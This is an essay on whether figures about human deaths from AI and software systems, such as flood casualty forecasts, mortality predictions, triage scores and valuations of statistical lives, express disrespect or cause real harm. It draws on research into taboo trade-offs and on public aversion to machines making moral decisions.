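# When AI systems put numbers on human deaths: disrespect, offence and real harm

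## Kinds of numbers about death, and what it means for one to express disrespect

Computer systems now supply many of the figures that people use when lives are at stake. Emergency offices run models that forecast how many people a flood or storm will kill. Hospitals use software to estimate a patient's chance of dying within a year, or to rank patients for scarce treatment. Language models, when asked, will weigh the lives of one group against those of another. Some of the people counted, and some of their relatives, take these figures as an insult. US Air Force officers made the same complaint in 1950 about a mathematical study of bombing.

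Suppose a river is threatening to flood a town. The county emergency office's flood model estimates that forty people in the lowest district will probably die if nobody leaves, and an official reads out the figure at a press conference. A woman in the district takes it as a warning, packs a bag and drives uphill. Her neighbour, whose father lives in a nursing home by the river, takes the same figure as a judgement of what the people there are worth, and concludes that the county has given up on forty people.

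### Forecasts, scores and valuations

The official gave a casualty forecast, which is an estimate of how many people will die, or have died, in an event. Events can show such an estimate to be right or wrong, though not always clearly. This one applied only "if nobody leaves", so if the buses run and three people die, the forecast was not wrong. A reporter who drops the condition makes "forty will die" sound like something the county has already accepted.

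Now suppose that a doctor at the nursing home enters the father's records into a program, and it returns a 30% chance that he will die within the year. This is a mortality prediction, an estimate of one person's chance of dying within a stated time, or of the time the person has left. The estimate is based on what happened to other people. The program's makers can check its calibration, that is, whether about 30% of the patients who get a figure of 30% go on to die. But whether the father lives or dies, the outcome won't show that his figure was mistaken. A triage score is a related number that staff use to rank patients for a treatment that cannot go to all of them at once. It may rest on the same survival estimate, but it also depends on a rule somebody has adopted about who goes first, and survival data cannot settle what that rule should be.

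To decide whether a higher levee would justify its cost, a county engineer multiplies the number of deaths it would prevent by a sum of money. That sum is a valuation. No observation of the river could confirm or refute it, because it is a statement about how much preventing a death matters. Government economists generally use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the total a group would pay for small cuts in risk that together prevent one expected death. Valuations can also weigh lives against other lives, with no money involved.

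The neighbour mistook a forecast for a valuation. The same mistake would turn the father's 30% into a judgement that he is not worth an ambulance, and a low triage ranking into a judgement that the patient is worth less than other people. It is easy to make because in each case the listener gets a bare figure next to a person or a group, usually from an authority that is about to decide something. Even people who know that a figure is a valuation often misread what it values. Alan Krupnick, an economist quoted in Resources for the Future's *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life*, corrects the common belief that the VSL is the price the government puts on a person: "it's the value of reducing your risk of death by a little bit."

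Sometimes, though, the suspicious listener has a point. If the county forecasts forty deaths and then leaves its buses in the depot, its inaction shows how it weighed forty people against fuel and overtime. The choice of what to predict can also express a judgment about value. Brown (2026) discusses a parallel dispute about social media feeds in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*. West, Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi had argued that feed algorithms are predictive and therefore not expressive. Brown doubts that being predictive rules out being expressive, and thinks the better question is what the designers are trying to predict, and why.

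A hospital case supports Brown's point. Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, cite an analysis by Obermeyer and colleagues of a commercial algorithm that a large hospital system used to assign extra care. The algorithm used the cost of a patient's care as a measure of how ill the patient was, which biased it against Black patients. All its outputs were predictions, and the problem was what its makers had set it to predict.

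### Statistical lives and identified lives

It also matters whether a number refers to anybody in particular. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point in a 1968 essay, "The Life You Save May Be Your Own". If a six-year-old girl needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, Schelling wrote, strangers will flood the post office with small donations. But if the public hears that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts will decline and slightly more patients will die preventable deaths, hardly anyone will weep or write a cheque.

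The girl is an identified life, because the person who may die is known. The future hospital patients are statistical lives, meaning expected deaths among people whom nobody can yet name. *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) gives the example of a city of one million where cleaner air lowers each resident's risk of early death by one in 500,000. The policy should save two lives (1,000,000 × 1/500,000), but each resident's risk falls by only 0.0002 percentage points, and no one can say which two people will be saved. Schelling proposed asking what people would pay for that small reduction in risk, without trying to price any named person's life.

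Schelling hoped in this way to avoid the moral dispute over pricing life. Banzhaf concludes that his approach made the dispute worse, partly because by the end of the year the statistical deaths have become the deaths of particular people. Banzhaf credits Linnerooth (1982) with an especially interesting account of this tension, in which a policy that values the risks at less than the whole lives they add up to can look like the murder of statistical people.

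Banzhaf traces the idea back to the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force. In 1949 the Air Force asked RAND to plan a first strike on the Soviet Union. RAND's analysts compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers and recommended filling the sky with cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, many of them decoys. Losses would be high. The analysts had given the lives of the aircrews a weight of zero, seemingly because they saw no way to quantify them, and the Air Force's commanders, many of them former pilots, were furious. Nobody at RAND had set out to call a pilot worthless. They had left a number out, and the omission did the insulting. (The commanders also wanted newer turbojets, which the study had passed over, so their anger was not purely about respect.)

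Software that makes predictions about individuals blurs Schelling's distinction. The father's 30% comes from data about strangers, but the doctor applies it to him. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, objects to a similar practice in courts, where judges consult algorithms that predict reoffending. Geddes borrows a thought experiment in which a ride-sharing car hits a pedestrian. In one version, an eyewitness who is right 80% of the time says the car was an Uber. In the other, there is no witness, but 80% of the ride-sharing cars in the area are Ubers. The probabilities match, yet people find the eyewitness a far more legitimate basis for holding Uber liable. One explanation is that people lose some control over their own fate when they are held responsible for what similar people did. That explanation fits courts better than hospitals, since nobody blames the father for the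 deaths of other men with weak hearts. But Geddes's worry that statistics about the group will crowd out knowledge of the person applies in hospitals too.

### Expressive harm, material harm and offence

To say that a number insults someone can mean several things. One is that it does her what the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the legal scholar Richard Pildes call expressive harm. In their *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000), a person suffers expressive harm when others treat her "according to principles that express negative or inappropriate attitudes toward her". Their example is a lawn covered in beer bottles. If the neighbours toss the bottles there, the owner has litter to pick up and has also suffered their rudeness. If a gale blows the bottles over from the neighbours' bin, she only has the litter to pick up.

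Two features of the definition matter for numbers. First, an act can express an attitude that the people behind it don't feel. Anderson and Pildes point out that lawmakers who deny Black citizens the vote pass a law that expresses contempt, even if every one of them feels none and only wants to win white votes. Second, an act can express an attitude without being meant to send a message. Anderson and Pildes count negligent and inconsiderate acts as expressive harms, and treat deliberate messages, such as neighbours dumping bottles in plain view to declare enmity, as a special case.

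Material harm is a loss that one can describe without saying what a number expresses, such as a death, a missed treatment or a worse allocation of ambulances. Offence is the reaction of people who find a number disrespectful, whether or not it has harmed anyone. Disrespect, offence and material harm often occur together, and people who complain may not separate them, but each can occur alone.

Expressive harm can occur even when no one loses anything or takes offence. For example, a planner might leave the county jail out of a flood forecast because, in the planner's view, inmates do not count. The river crests a foot below the wall, nobody drowns, and nobody ever opens the planner's spreadsheet. The planner has still treated the inmates as less than other people. Diberardino and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a hiring algorithm unjustly rejects a job seeker who dislikes the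 company and happily takes a job elsewhere. They call the rejection a wrong without a harm, following the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defines a harm as a setback to someone's interests and a wrong as unjust treatment. Philosophers dispute whether expressive harm is properly a harm, but we still need a term for conduct like the planner's.

Material harm can occur without disrespect or offence. Suppose doctors use a cancer screening program in line with the best evidence, but it misses a tumour and the patient dies sooner than she might have. Diberardino and colleagues class such errors as harms that need not wrong anyone, provided the use of the program was justified. If the family accept that the miss was an honest mistake, there is no offence either.

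The neighbour by the river may be a case of offence alone. Suppose the forecast was sound and the county used it to send buses, the first of them to the nursing home. Then the neighbour's anger was real, but neither the figure nor its use harmed anyone.

Offence can still lead to material harm. A patient who hears a low triage score as contempt may walk out of the hospital and die at home. In *Of Crosses and Confederate Monuments*, Schragger makes a similar distinction for governments, between denigrating speech that causes material harm and speech that is wrong because of the meaning it conveys. Anderson and Pildes go further and argue that the two kinds of harm can't be added on a single scale. In their view, respect determines which reasons a decision-maker may act on, and the decision-maker weighs losses only afterwards. So if a county left the jail out of its forecast because of contempt,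 it could not justify the omission by showing that it freed a bus that saved five people elsewhere.

### Who speaks when a machine gives the number

It is harder to tell who is responsible for any disrespect in the flood case than when a neighbour is rude, because at least four parties were involved in the figure "forty". A company built the model, the county office chose to run it and publish the result, the model generated the figure, and an official read it aloud. *Truthful AI* (2021) calls the builder of such a system the "developer" and whoever decides where it operates, and perhaps sets its objectives, the "principal". One organisation may be both.

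Courts have begun to attribute an AI system's statements to the company that runs it. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. The court rejected the defence that users can check the summaries themselves and called them "above all an expression of Google's business activities". In July, Google failed to escape a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements made by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Both cases concern false statements, so they do not settle who is responsible for a figure that is accurate and demeaning. The law also has not settled whether AI is a speaker or a product, the two rival views described in *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (2026). If it is a product, an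 insulting figure looks like a manufacturing fault, not something anyone has said to the people it concerns.

Whether the model itself can be the speaker is disputed. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, report an argument by Butlin and Viebahn that today's chatbots cannot make assertions because nobody can sanction them, since a chatbot doesn't care about losing credibility. Williams and Bayne themselves place chatbot output in between, as "proto-assertion", which they compare to the speech of toddlers. They also consider whether a machine speaks as a proxy, like an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. They doubt that this works as a general account, but concede that it is clearer whom the machine speaks for when, say, a police department lets an AI system issue traffic fines and stands behind them. The county is in much the same position as that police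 department. A resident who asks a general chatbot the same question gets a figure that no one in particular has endorsed.

Readers can judge whether a number is disrespectful without settling whether the model has an inner life. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) defines demeaning output by how it disempowers a social group, so an analyst can apply the definition without crediting the system with intentions. Anderson and Pildes likewise ask about the principle behind the treatment, but somebody must hold that principle for the number to express disrespect. A county that publishes a model's output without ever asking whom the model leaves out is inconsiderate, like a neighbour who leaves the bin unlatched before every gale. A chatbot answering someone at midnight is the hard case, because the nearest candidate for carelessness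 is its developer, who is at some distance from the particular answer.

Another difference is whether a person considered the individual case. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) asked people to think aloud about decisions by algorithms, and many called the process impersonal or dehumanising. One complained that "there's no sense of negotiation". Human officials also reduce people to numbers, as *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) concedes, but when the process is fully automated, usually nobody considers anything further about the person. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes that before applying a statistical rule to someone, the decision-maker should rule out that this person is an exception, taking more care where the possible harm is greater. The father's doctor would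 have to ask what information about him the program lacked, though the decision could still go against him. This requirement matters for triage scores and mortality predictions, but very little for the forecast of forty, where there was no individual case to weigh.

So anyone who has to decide whether to publish such a number, or answer a complaint about one, has to ask both whether people will take it as disrespect and whether they would be right. The neighbour by the river took offence even though the county was sending buses. The planner did treat the inmates with contempt, but they never heard about it and so did not complain.

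## Predicting when people will take offence

The woman who drove uphill and the neighbour who gave up on the county heard the same figure from the same official but reacted differently. To predict how people will react to a number, we need to know which things they refuse to see weighed against each other. Psychologists have studied this refusal since the 1990s, mostly by describing a decision to volunteers and asking how angry it makes them. More recently, they have asked the same questions about decisions made by machines. Nearly all the volunteers are onlookers rating a stranger's decision about someone else's child. Their anger is a fair guide to how the public will react to a number, but it is less reliable for people who are personally affected, such as the neighbour with a father in the nursing home.

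### Sacred values and taboo trade-offs

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues define a sacred value as one that a community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance", so that nobody may compare it with ordinary goods or exchange it for them. Life is the clearest example. A choice between a life and money is a taboo trade-off, and a choice between one life and another is a tragic one. The definition covers what people profess, and Tetlock and colleagues concede in a footnote that people's choices may contradict it.

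To explain why some comparisons offend people and others are only difficult, *Taboo Trade-offs* (Fiske and Tetlock, 1997) sorts relationships into four kinds. In communal sharing, members of a group use something together without keeping count, as residents do with police protection. Authority ranking puts people in order, for instance when veterans get priority for government jobs. In equality matching, people keep score one for one, and in market pricing they deal in ratios and prices. People take offence when someone values a thing from one kind of relationship by the rules of another. They are angriest when someone puts a price on something they share, while sharing something that normally has a price may even seem nice.

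Most residents of the river town would probably place flood rescue under communal sharing. If the county puts bus overtime next to the forty people in the lowest district in its statement, it treats rescue as a purchase, even if it then pays the overtime.

Fiske and Tetlock write that "to compare is to destroy". Being a parent or a friend partly means refusing to make certain comparisons, so a father who works out the price at which he would sell his daughter has already failed her, however high the price. An exchange that is taboo in one culture may be unremarkable in another.

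People within one country also differ over what should not be bought and sold. Between 1991 and 1994, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 undergraduates from American campus political groups and asked them to judge ordinary purchases, such as food or a house, and taboo ones, such as votes, body organs and the right to adopt an orphan. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were all far angrier about the taboo purchases, while libertarians hardly minded them. Socialists objected even to some of the ordinary purchases, and liberals disliked paying for medical and legal services more than conservatives did. Only the broad pattern deserves much trust, because the study included just twelve libertarians and fourteen socialists.

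The researchers also asked some of the students to volunteer against a made-up ballot measure that would legalise the sale of adoption rights. Liberals and conservatives who had just read the taboo list rated their willingness at about 5.6 out of 7, compared with about 4.4 for those asked before they read it. Reading about the trades made them more willing to campaign, which an office expecting complaints about a number may want to bear in mind.

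### The child, the money and the other child

The second experiment in the same paper is the most relevant to putting numbers on deaths. Each of 228 participants read one of eight versions of a story about Robert, who directs health care management at a major hospital. In half the versions, a five-year-old called Johnny needs a liver transplant that will cost the hospital $1,000,000, money it could spend on better equipment and on salaries to attract talented doctors. In the other half, Johnny and an equally sick six-year-old both need the only available liver. Robert either finds the decision easy and makes it quickly, or finds it very difficult and makes it after much thought. He then either saves Johnny or does not.

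The researchers built an outrage score from participants' seven-point ratings of the decision and their feelings about it. When Robert had to choose between saving Johnny and keeping a million for the hospital, outrage averaged 2.45 if he saved Johnny and 5.41 if he kept the money. When he had to choose between Johnny and another boy, outrage was about the same whichever boy he saved (3.72 and 3.81).

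| What Robert weighs | Outrage when he decides quickly | Outrage when he decides slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny against $1,000,000 | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Johnny against another child | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Participants were angriest at Robert when he agonised and then chose the money (5.71), and least angry when he saved Johnny without hesitating (1.51). They also most wanted to punish him when he chose the money after long thought. When he thought long about the money but saved Johnny, participants were less outraged but unusually willing to volunteer for an organ donation campaign. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that participants felt uneasy because he had come close to choosing the money.

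That remark explains much of the table. Onlookers take hesitation as a sign that someone found two options nearly equal. A million dollars should not be nearly equal to a child, so a long pause reflects very badly on Robert. Similarly, if a stranger offers you money to betray a friend and you ask for the weekend to think it over, refusing on Monday doesn't fully make up for having hesitated. But another sick child should count equally with Johnny, so a quick answer suggests that Robert hardly considered one of the boys, while a slow one shows that he took both seriously. In both cases participants seem to have judged Robert by the principle he appeared to hold, which is also what Anderson and Pildes consider when deciding whether an act expresses disrespect.

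A published calculation may make people think worse of an agency, as the long pause did with Robert, because it proves that somebody weighed lives against money. Mock jurors have likewise punished companies for analysing what a safety repair would cost before deciding against it. When the choice is between lives, a quick decision looks worse than a slow one. A program that ranks two patients in a few milliseconds resembles the director who found the choice easy, and staff who want to avoid giving that impression would have to show the care that went into the ranking rule. No experiment here tests either inference directly, since Robert was a person and published no figures.

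The study has three weaknesses. It split 228 people across eight versions, so each version had fewer than thirty readers. Its wording tied speed to ease, so the results cannot show whether participants minded the hours Robert spent or the difficulty he felt. Part of the million dollars would have gone on salaries, perhaps the least sympathetic use of hospital money.

### Changing the description

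If the million dollars would otherwise have paid for nurses on a ward where other children were dying, Robert's choice would have been a tragic one, even though the sums and the hospital were the same. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people who are outraged by taboo trade-offs often go along with them once someone redescribes them as routine or tragic. He calls the moral boundary "alternately punitively rigid and forgivingly flexible".

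An official can cite the needs of other communities honestly or dishonestly. If the county holds back two buses because a hospital downstream needs them, saying so corrects the false impression that it was saving on overtime. If the buses are just parked, talk of "other communities in need" is deceptive. Fiske and Tetlock describe tactics that decision-makers use to deflect blame, including obscuring the trade-off, passing it to someone else and putting it off. They add that openly explaining the trade-off is likely to work worst of all for someone who only wants to avoid trouble. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a number was fair.

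People also give up very little by being outraged. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Sacred versus Pseudo-sacred Values*, note that research on deference to sacred values has mostly dealt with low stakes. They argue that deference must fall as the stakes rise, because nobody can spend without limit on every sacred cause. They call a value that gives way like this pseudo-sacred. Schelling's Massachusetts taxpayers, who would not weep over a few preventable hospital deaths, are an example. Another might be a resident who says that no levee is too expensive and then votes against the tax to build it. This is an argument about scarcity more than an experimental finding, and the resident may still be sincere. But it suggests that an angry response to a figure is poor evidence of what the same person would pay to change it.

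Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin (2007) reached a similar view in *What's bad is easy*. They gave 248 people, mostly students at the University of Oregon, short accounts of proposals such as a carmaker declining a recall because repairs would cost too much for the lives saved, or a power company cutting bills even though more children would die of asthma. Participants rated their disapproval, chose reasons for it, and named the smallest saving that would make them accept the proposal. Their answers were consistent, but Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded that the dollar sums expressed attitudes rather than prices, and that feeling drove the taboo responses more than reasoning did.

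A little time to think may not calm people down. *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs* presented morally repugnant scenarios to roughly 1,500 people, hurrying some and making others wait before answering, and found no significant difference between the two groups' judgements. The wait averaged under a minute per scenario, so the result suggests that these judgements don't come from a flash of temper that passes in seconds, but it doesn't show whether a week or a conversation would change them.

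### Accurate statistics that offend

Statistics can offend people even when no one is weighing money against lives. Tetlock and colleagues use the term "forbidden base rates" for statistics that a careful forecaster would want to use but that a community finds offensive to apply to individuals. In their test, 199 undergraduates read about an insurance executive with three high-risk towns, where fire or burglary damaged 10% of houses each year, and three low-risk towns, where the rate was under 1%. Some participants also read that the high-risk towns were 85% Black. Overall, participants were angrier at an executive who refused to insure the high-risk towns than at one who charged everyone the same. Students with liberal views on race were angriest when the executive refused to insure high-risk towns that were mostly Black.

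Those liberal students were no more likely than others to dispute the statistics, but they agreed more strongly that the company should not use the figures, whether or not they were true. Their objection is a stronger version of the neighbour's complaint, and proving the figure accurate does not answer it.

In a follow-up, 330 people played insurance agents and set a premium for a homeowner in a high-risk district, where the company's accountants put the lowest price that would earn a fair profit at $1,000. Some then learned that the district was 70% Black and could revise their price. Of the 52 racial liberals, 27 lowered it. Only 2 of the 48 racial conservatives did, and 11 people, nearly all conservatives, raised theirs. The liberals had used the figure without complaint until they learned which people it described. Similarly, a hospital's mortality model that relies on postcodes could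 draw no objections until a journalist maps its scores. People seem to be less outraged by discrimination from an algorithm than from a person, but less outrage doesn't help the people who get low scores.

### When a machine makes the choice

The decision-makers discussed so far have all been human. In *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs* (2022), Dietvorst and Bartels proposed that people object to algorithms because they expect algorithms to do by design roughly what Robert was disgraced for, which is to put everything on one scale and pick the option that scores highest. They call this maximising. Someone chooses an outcome in advance, and the program uses the available data to get as much of it as possible. One example is a navigation app that minimises driving time. Dietvorst and Bartels tested the idea in a series of experiments with people recruited on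 Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

The researchers first checked whether people think algorithms decide by weighing measurable costs and benefits alone. About 700 participants read about one of seven decisions that a health insurer makes, ranging from when to send a renewal reminder to whether to cover a prescribed medicine. They rated how far an employee, and how far an algorithm, would decide in this way. The algorithm scored 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale, and the gap was about the same for trivial and grave decisions.

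A further 706 people imagined being customers of an insurer that planned to give one of these decisions to an algorithm, and said how likely they would be to switch to a competitor. The average was 1.81 out of 5 when the algorithm would choose who got advertisements and 3.38 when it would decide on prescriptions. Across the seven decisions, people were more inclined to switch when they saw the decision as carrying more moral weight. The correlation was 0.93, but it is based on only seven data points. Among individuals the correlation was lower, at 0.42, and the relationship held even among people who had read about the same decision. People who thought maximising was unacceptable for the decision they read about were also more willing to switch.

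In the next two experiments, 201 and 405 participants respectively considered six choices between two groups of people who differed only in age, number and sex. The chosen group might get a shop's coupons or flyer, a greeting at the door, the last table in a restaurant, early repair of the electricity after a storm, or rescue by helicopter during a severe flood. The researchers told everyone that a human and an algorithm were equally accurate, then asked which should decide, on a scale from 1 (only the human) to 7 (only the algorithm).

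The published table of results seems to have kept its row labels from the insurance study, but the row with by far the highest ratings for importance and moral weight is almost certainly the helicopter. Its averages were 3.09 and 3.18, leaning towards the human, while the least weighty decision averaged 4.41 and 4.51, leaning slightly towards the algorithm. People therefore preferred a human to direct the helicopter, but the preference was modest and opinions varied widely. When the researchers accounted for how important people thought a decision was, its perceived moral weight still predicted a preference for the human, and importance added little.

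The last experiment, with 1,605 people, tried to separate objections to algorithms from objections to cost-benefit decisions. An insurer replaced the employee who decided which prescriptions to cover with either a new employee or an algorithm. In half the versions, it also announced that the replacement would learn to decide only by weighing measurable costs and benefits. Average willingness to switch insurer, out of 5, was 2.10 for the ordinary employee and 2.66 for the employee with this training. For the algorithm it was 2.91 without the training and 3.08 with it. The training therefore cut the gap between employee and algorithm from 0.81 to 0.42. About half of the objection to the algorithm seems to be an objection to how people assume it decides.

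Dietvorst and Bartels suggest that people expect even a trained employee to keep some sense of right and wrong. Their setting is also a problem, because a customer who hears that an insurer will maximise "concrete measures of outcomes" may well suspect that the outcome is profit. No participant in the series read about an algorithm that explicitly maximised the number of lives saved, the kind emergency planners would defend. Objections to that kind might be weaker, but the helicopter result gives only a hint of this because the researchers did not state the rescue algorithm's goal.

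In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, a set of nine studies from 2018, Bigman and Gray looked for the other source of offence in what people think a machine is. They asked volunteers in the United States and Canada how acceptable it was for a person or a computer to make the same decision. On a five-point scale, people rated a human driver 4.33 and an autonomous program 2.80 for life-and-death choices on the road. For parole decisions, a human committee scored 3.42 and a supercomputer 1.80. A doctor who chose a risky operation on an injured child who then died scored 2.81, and a computer that made the same choice with the same result scored 1.91. The gap also appeared for a missile strike that missed a terrorist and killed four children, and it reappeared when the researchers reran that study without the sentences contrasting the officer's compassion with the computer's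 lack of it.

People rated the doctor higher than the machine, 3.43 to 2.71, even when the operation succeeded and the child regained control of his body. Similarly, if a county lets a program direct its evacuation and everybody lives, some residents will still object to how it was done.

Bigman and Gray's explanation is that people think a moral decision needs a mind that can both reason and feel, and see machines as having limited ability to reason and almost none to feel. In several of their studies, ratings of the machine's mind accounted statistically for much of the gap, but this shows only that the two sets of opinions are correlated. Their attempt to change how people saw the machine's mind gave the explanation less support. Participants who heard the hospital computer speak in an expressive voice and describe its emotions credited it with slightly more feeling, but were no more willing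 to let it decide. Bigman and Gray suspect that people found a computer claiming emotions uncanny.

Two changes did make a difference. The first was to have the computer advise the doctor. Of 100 people offered a choice, 64 wanted the doctor to decide after hearing the computer's recommendation, 32 wanted the doctor alone to decide, and 4 wanted the computer alone to decide. This may be the most useful result in the literature for numbers on death, because most of those numbers are used as advice. A mortality prediction on a doctor's screen resembles the arrangement most people preferred, provided that the doctor really does decide. The second change was to show that the computer was more accurate. When people had to choose between a doctor who was right 75% of the time and a computer that was right 95% of the time, 72% picked the computer, compared with 7% when the two were equally accurate.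 But when separate groups each rated only the doctor or only the computer, the computer's higher success rate made no difference, even though everyone had read that doctors average 75%. A hospital that advertises its program's accuracy will therefore probably get little credit for it unless it also shows the doctors' record alongside.

### How far the findings travel

Three related studies support the main result about machines, that people prefer humans to make moral decisions. Dietvorst and Bartels found this preference in choices with moral weight, and Bigman and Gray found it across driving, parole, medicine and war. In an experiment by Jago (2019), which Dietvorst and Bartels cite, people expected humans to make more ethical decisions than machines in five settings. However, different researchers ran these studies and asked different questions, and none repeated another's procedure.

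A bigger limitation is that most participants were American, and many were students or paid online volunteers. Bigman and Gray suggest that people in Japan, who may be more used to robots in daily life, might accept machine decisions more readily. Fiske and Tetlock's theory also gives a reason to expect such differences, since cultures apply different kinds of relationship to the same goods. A health ministry in Tokyo or Nairobi therefore couldn't assume that these averages apply to its own population.

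These participants also gave their answers before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The more recent *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (Westerbeek, de León and van Weert, 2026) analysed answers from 3,915 members of a panel drawn to represent Dutch households. On a seven-point scale, respondents tended to agree that more automated decision-making in healthcare would be risky (4.82). They were lukewarm on whether it would be helpful (3.51) and doubtful that it would be fairer (3.10). People who thought physicians could tell AI-made content from human-made content were more likely to expect automation to be fair and helpful, which Westerbeek and colleagues read as a sign that trust depends on human oversight. But recognising AI-made content is quite different from overseeing a medical algorithm, and familiarity with AI was the strongest factor in whether people expected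 automation to be helpful. People more familiar with AI also saw slightly more risk. The survey covered automation in general, so it doesn't show whether attitudes to AI making life-and-death choices have softened.

### A checklist

Anyone about to release a number on deaths can check it against the features below. Items ending in "vignettes only" are based solely on reactions to invented scenarios.

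- Does the statement set lives beside money? In the hospital experiment outrage was greatest when money won. There is also evidence from outside vignettes: Lichtenstein and colleagues mention respondents to surveys on compensation for environmental damage who filled the margins with long complaints about the researchers' insensitivity.
- Does it show somebody thinking hard about whether a life is worth the money, or choosing quickly between two lives? Both angered participants in the hospital experiment, which is a single study. Vignettes only.
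- Did the person lose out? Participants largely forgave Robert for weighing Johnny against the money as long as Johnny got the liver. Vignettes only.
- Does a high-risk group turn out to be a racial or other protected group? The insurance experiments suggest that proving the figure accurate will not settle the complaint. They did not concern deaths. Vignettes only, including the one in which participants set the prices themselves.
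- Will people believe that a machine took the decision? Bigman and Gray's participants accepted advice from a computer far more readily than a ruling by one. Vignettes only for life-and-death choices. The Dutch survey found general unease about automated decisions in healthcare.
- Does the method appear to chase one measurable result, and could the audience suspect that the result is profit? Dietvorst and Bartels found that this counts against human employees as well as algorithms. Vignettes only.
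- Who is listening? Libertarian students shrugged at trades that angered nearly everyone else, and people who saw more moral weight in a decision objected more to an algorithm making it. Vignettes only, and mostly American.
- Has the calculation left anyone out, or counted them as zero? None of these experiments tested omission. The evidence is the Air Force's quarrel with RAND, which was real but only partly about the missing aircrews.

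## Testing whether the offence points to a real harm

An office can foresee an angry complaint about a number without knowing whether the complaint is justified. That depends partly on whether a demeaning act is bad in itself or only because of its effects, which philosophers and lawyers have debated in relation to laws and markets. Any official who answers such a complaint takes a side in that debate. An official who thinks only effects matter will dismiss the complaint from the neighbour by the river as soon as the buses arrive, while one who thinks meaning matters too will still want to know what the county's statement expressed.

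### Does meaning matter apart from effects?

Anderson and Pildes hold that people can wrong someone through the attitude they express, and their argument depends on reasons for acting. Suppose you stay away from your mother while she is in hospital. If you have a contagious illness and fear infecting her, you have done nothing wrong. If you stay away because hospitals are unpleasant, you are being callous, even though she is without your company in both cases. Avoiding unpleasantness is a good reason to turn off the television but a bad reason to leave your mother alone. In the same way, a county might send no ambulance to a nursing home because the road is flooded, or because the residents are old. The residents go without an ambulance either way, but only the second reason wrongs them in Anderson and Pildes's sense.

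No person or group has the final say on what attitude an act expresses. Anderson and Pildes describe a white man who arrives at a hotel and drops his car keys into the hands of a Black man in a business suit, taking him for the valet. The act is insulting even if he sincerely meant no offence. Anderson and Pildes also accept that the targets' reaction cannot decide the question alone. When the city of Memphis put up a traffic barrier that closed an all-white area to mostly Black drivers, Black residents testified that it humiliated them, but the US Supreme Court found no violation of the Constitution. Anderson and Pildes leave open whether the ruling was right on the facts. General opinion can also be wrong. Men in American offices used to compliment women colleagues on their looks, and most people saw no insult in it until feminists pointed out that men did not treat each other that way.

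Anderson and Pildes judge an interpretation by whether it makes sense given the community's history and its other practices. An official can check, for example, whether the county has described richer districts in the same terms and whether it has ignored this district before.

The legal scholar Matthew Adler rejected expressive theories in *Expressive Theories of Law: A Skeptical Overview* (2000). As Koppelman explains in *On the Moral Foundations of Legal Expressivism* (2001), Adler starts from a simple utilitarianism that counts only people's preferences, adds other moral considerations one at a time, including rights and duties, and finds no stage at which the meaning of a law has to count for its own sake. A law that brands a group as inferior may damage its members' self-respect, lower their standing or cut them off from good things, but whether it does depends on circumstances, such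 as whether anyone is listening.

To show where this leads, Koppelman imagines King Rex, a racist whose subjects all think him an idiot. Rex stamps the papers of Black and Jewish citizens in red letters, fines them for walking in the parks and proclaims them inferior. A private fund repays every fine, nobody adopts the king's opinions, and the people he insults feel only contempt for him. On Adler's view, as Koppelman reads it, these citizens have nothing to complain about.

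Koppelman thinks people want and deserve recognition as equals, a need that Rousseau and Hegel treated as basic to human life. He gives the real example of Thurgood Marshall, the US Supreme Court justice. Tourists who wandered into the justices' private lift took Marshall for the operator and asked for the first floor. Marshall played along and enjoyed telling the story for years. He suffered no distress, but the tourists still had reason to be embarrassed. Steven Smith, another legal scholar, objected that satisfying the need for respect is just one more good consequence. Koppelman partly agrees, but replies that the insult to Marshall was complete before it had any consequences.

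In a response titled *Linguistic meaning, nonlinguistic "expression," and the multiple variants of expressivism*, Adler explains that the earlier article argued only against the idea that official acts matter morally because of their linguistic meaning, the kind that sentences have. It took no position on the attitudes that an act reveals, which are what Anderson and Pildes care about. So Adler's objection still applies to a resident who says that the county "sent a message" by publishing the figure of forty, but not to one who says that the planners worked as if the people in the jail did not exist.

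For most numbers about death, officials can act without settling the dispute. The numbers usually feed into decisions, so officials can inspect their effects, and Koppelman notes that Adler accepts rules based on expression where it is a good proxy for damage. Cases like the planner's unopened spreadsheet, which involved contempt but no loss, are harder. I find it difficult to believe that nothing went wrong there, though the wrong is small beside a preventable death.

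### Should people change what a number means to them?

Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski, philosophers who defend markets in a wide range of goods, would say that if people take a number as an insult only by convention, and the convention leads to deaths, they should change the convention. They make the case in *Markets without Symbolic Limits* (2015), a summary of their journal article published by Bleeding Heart Libertarians. The article is about what they call semiotic objections. These are complaints that selling something, such as a kidney, communicates the wrong attitude towards it, apart from any exploitation or injury.

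Their first premise is that signs of respect vary. In a passage from their book that the economist Bryan Caplan (2015) reproduced, King Darius of Persia asks some Greeks whether they would eat their dead fathers. They recoil, because they believe a respectful son burns the body. The Callatians, who eat their dead fathers, recoil at burning them. Both peoples believe they owe their fathers respect and differ only about how to show it.

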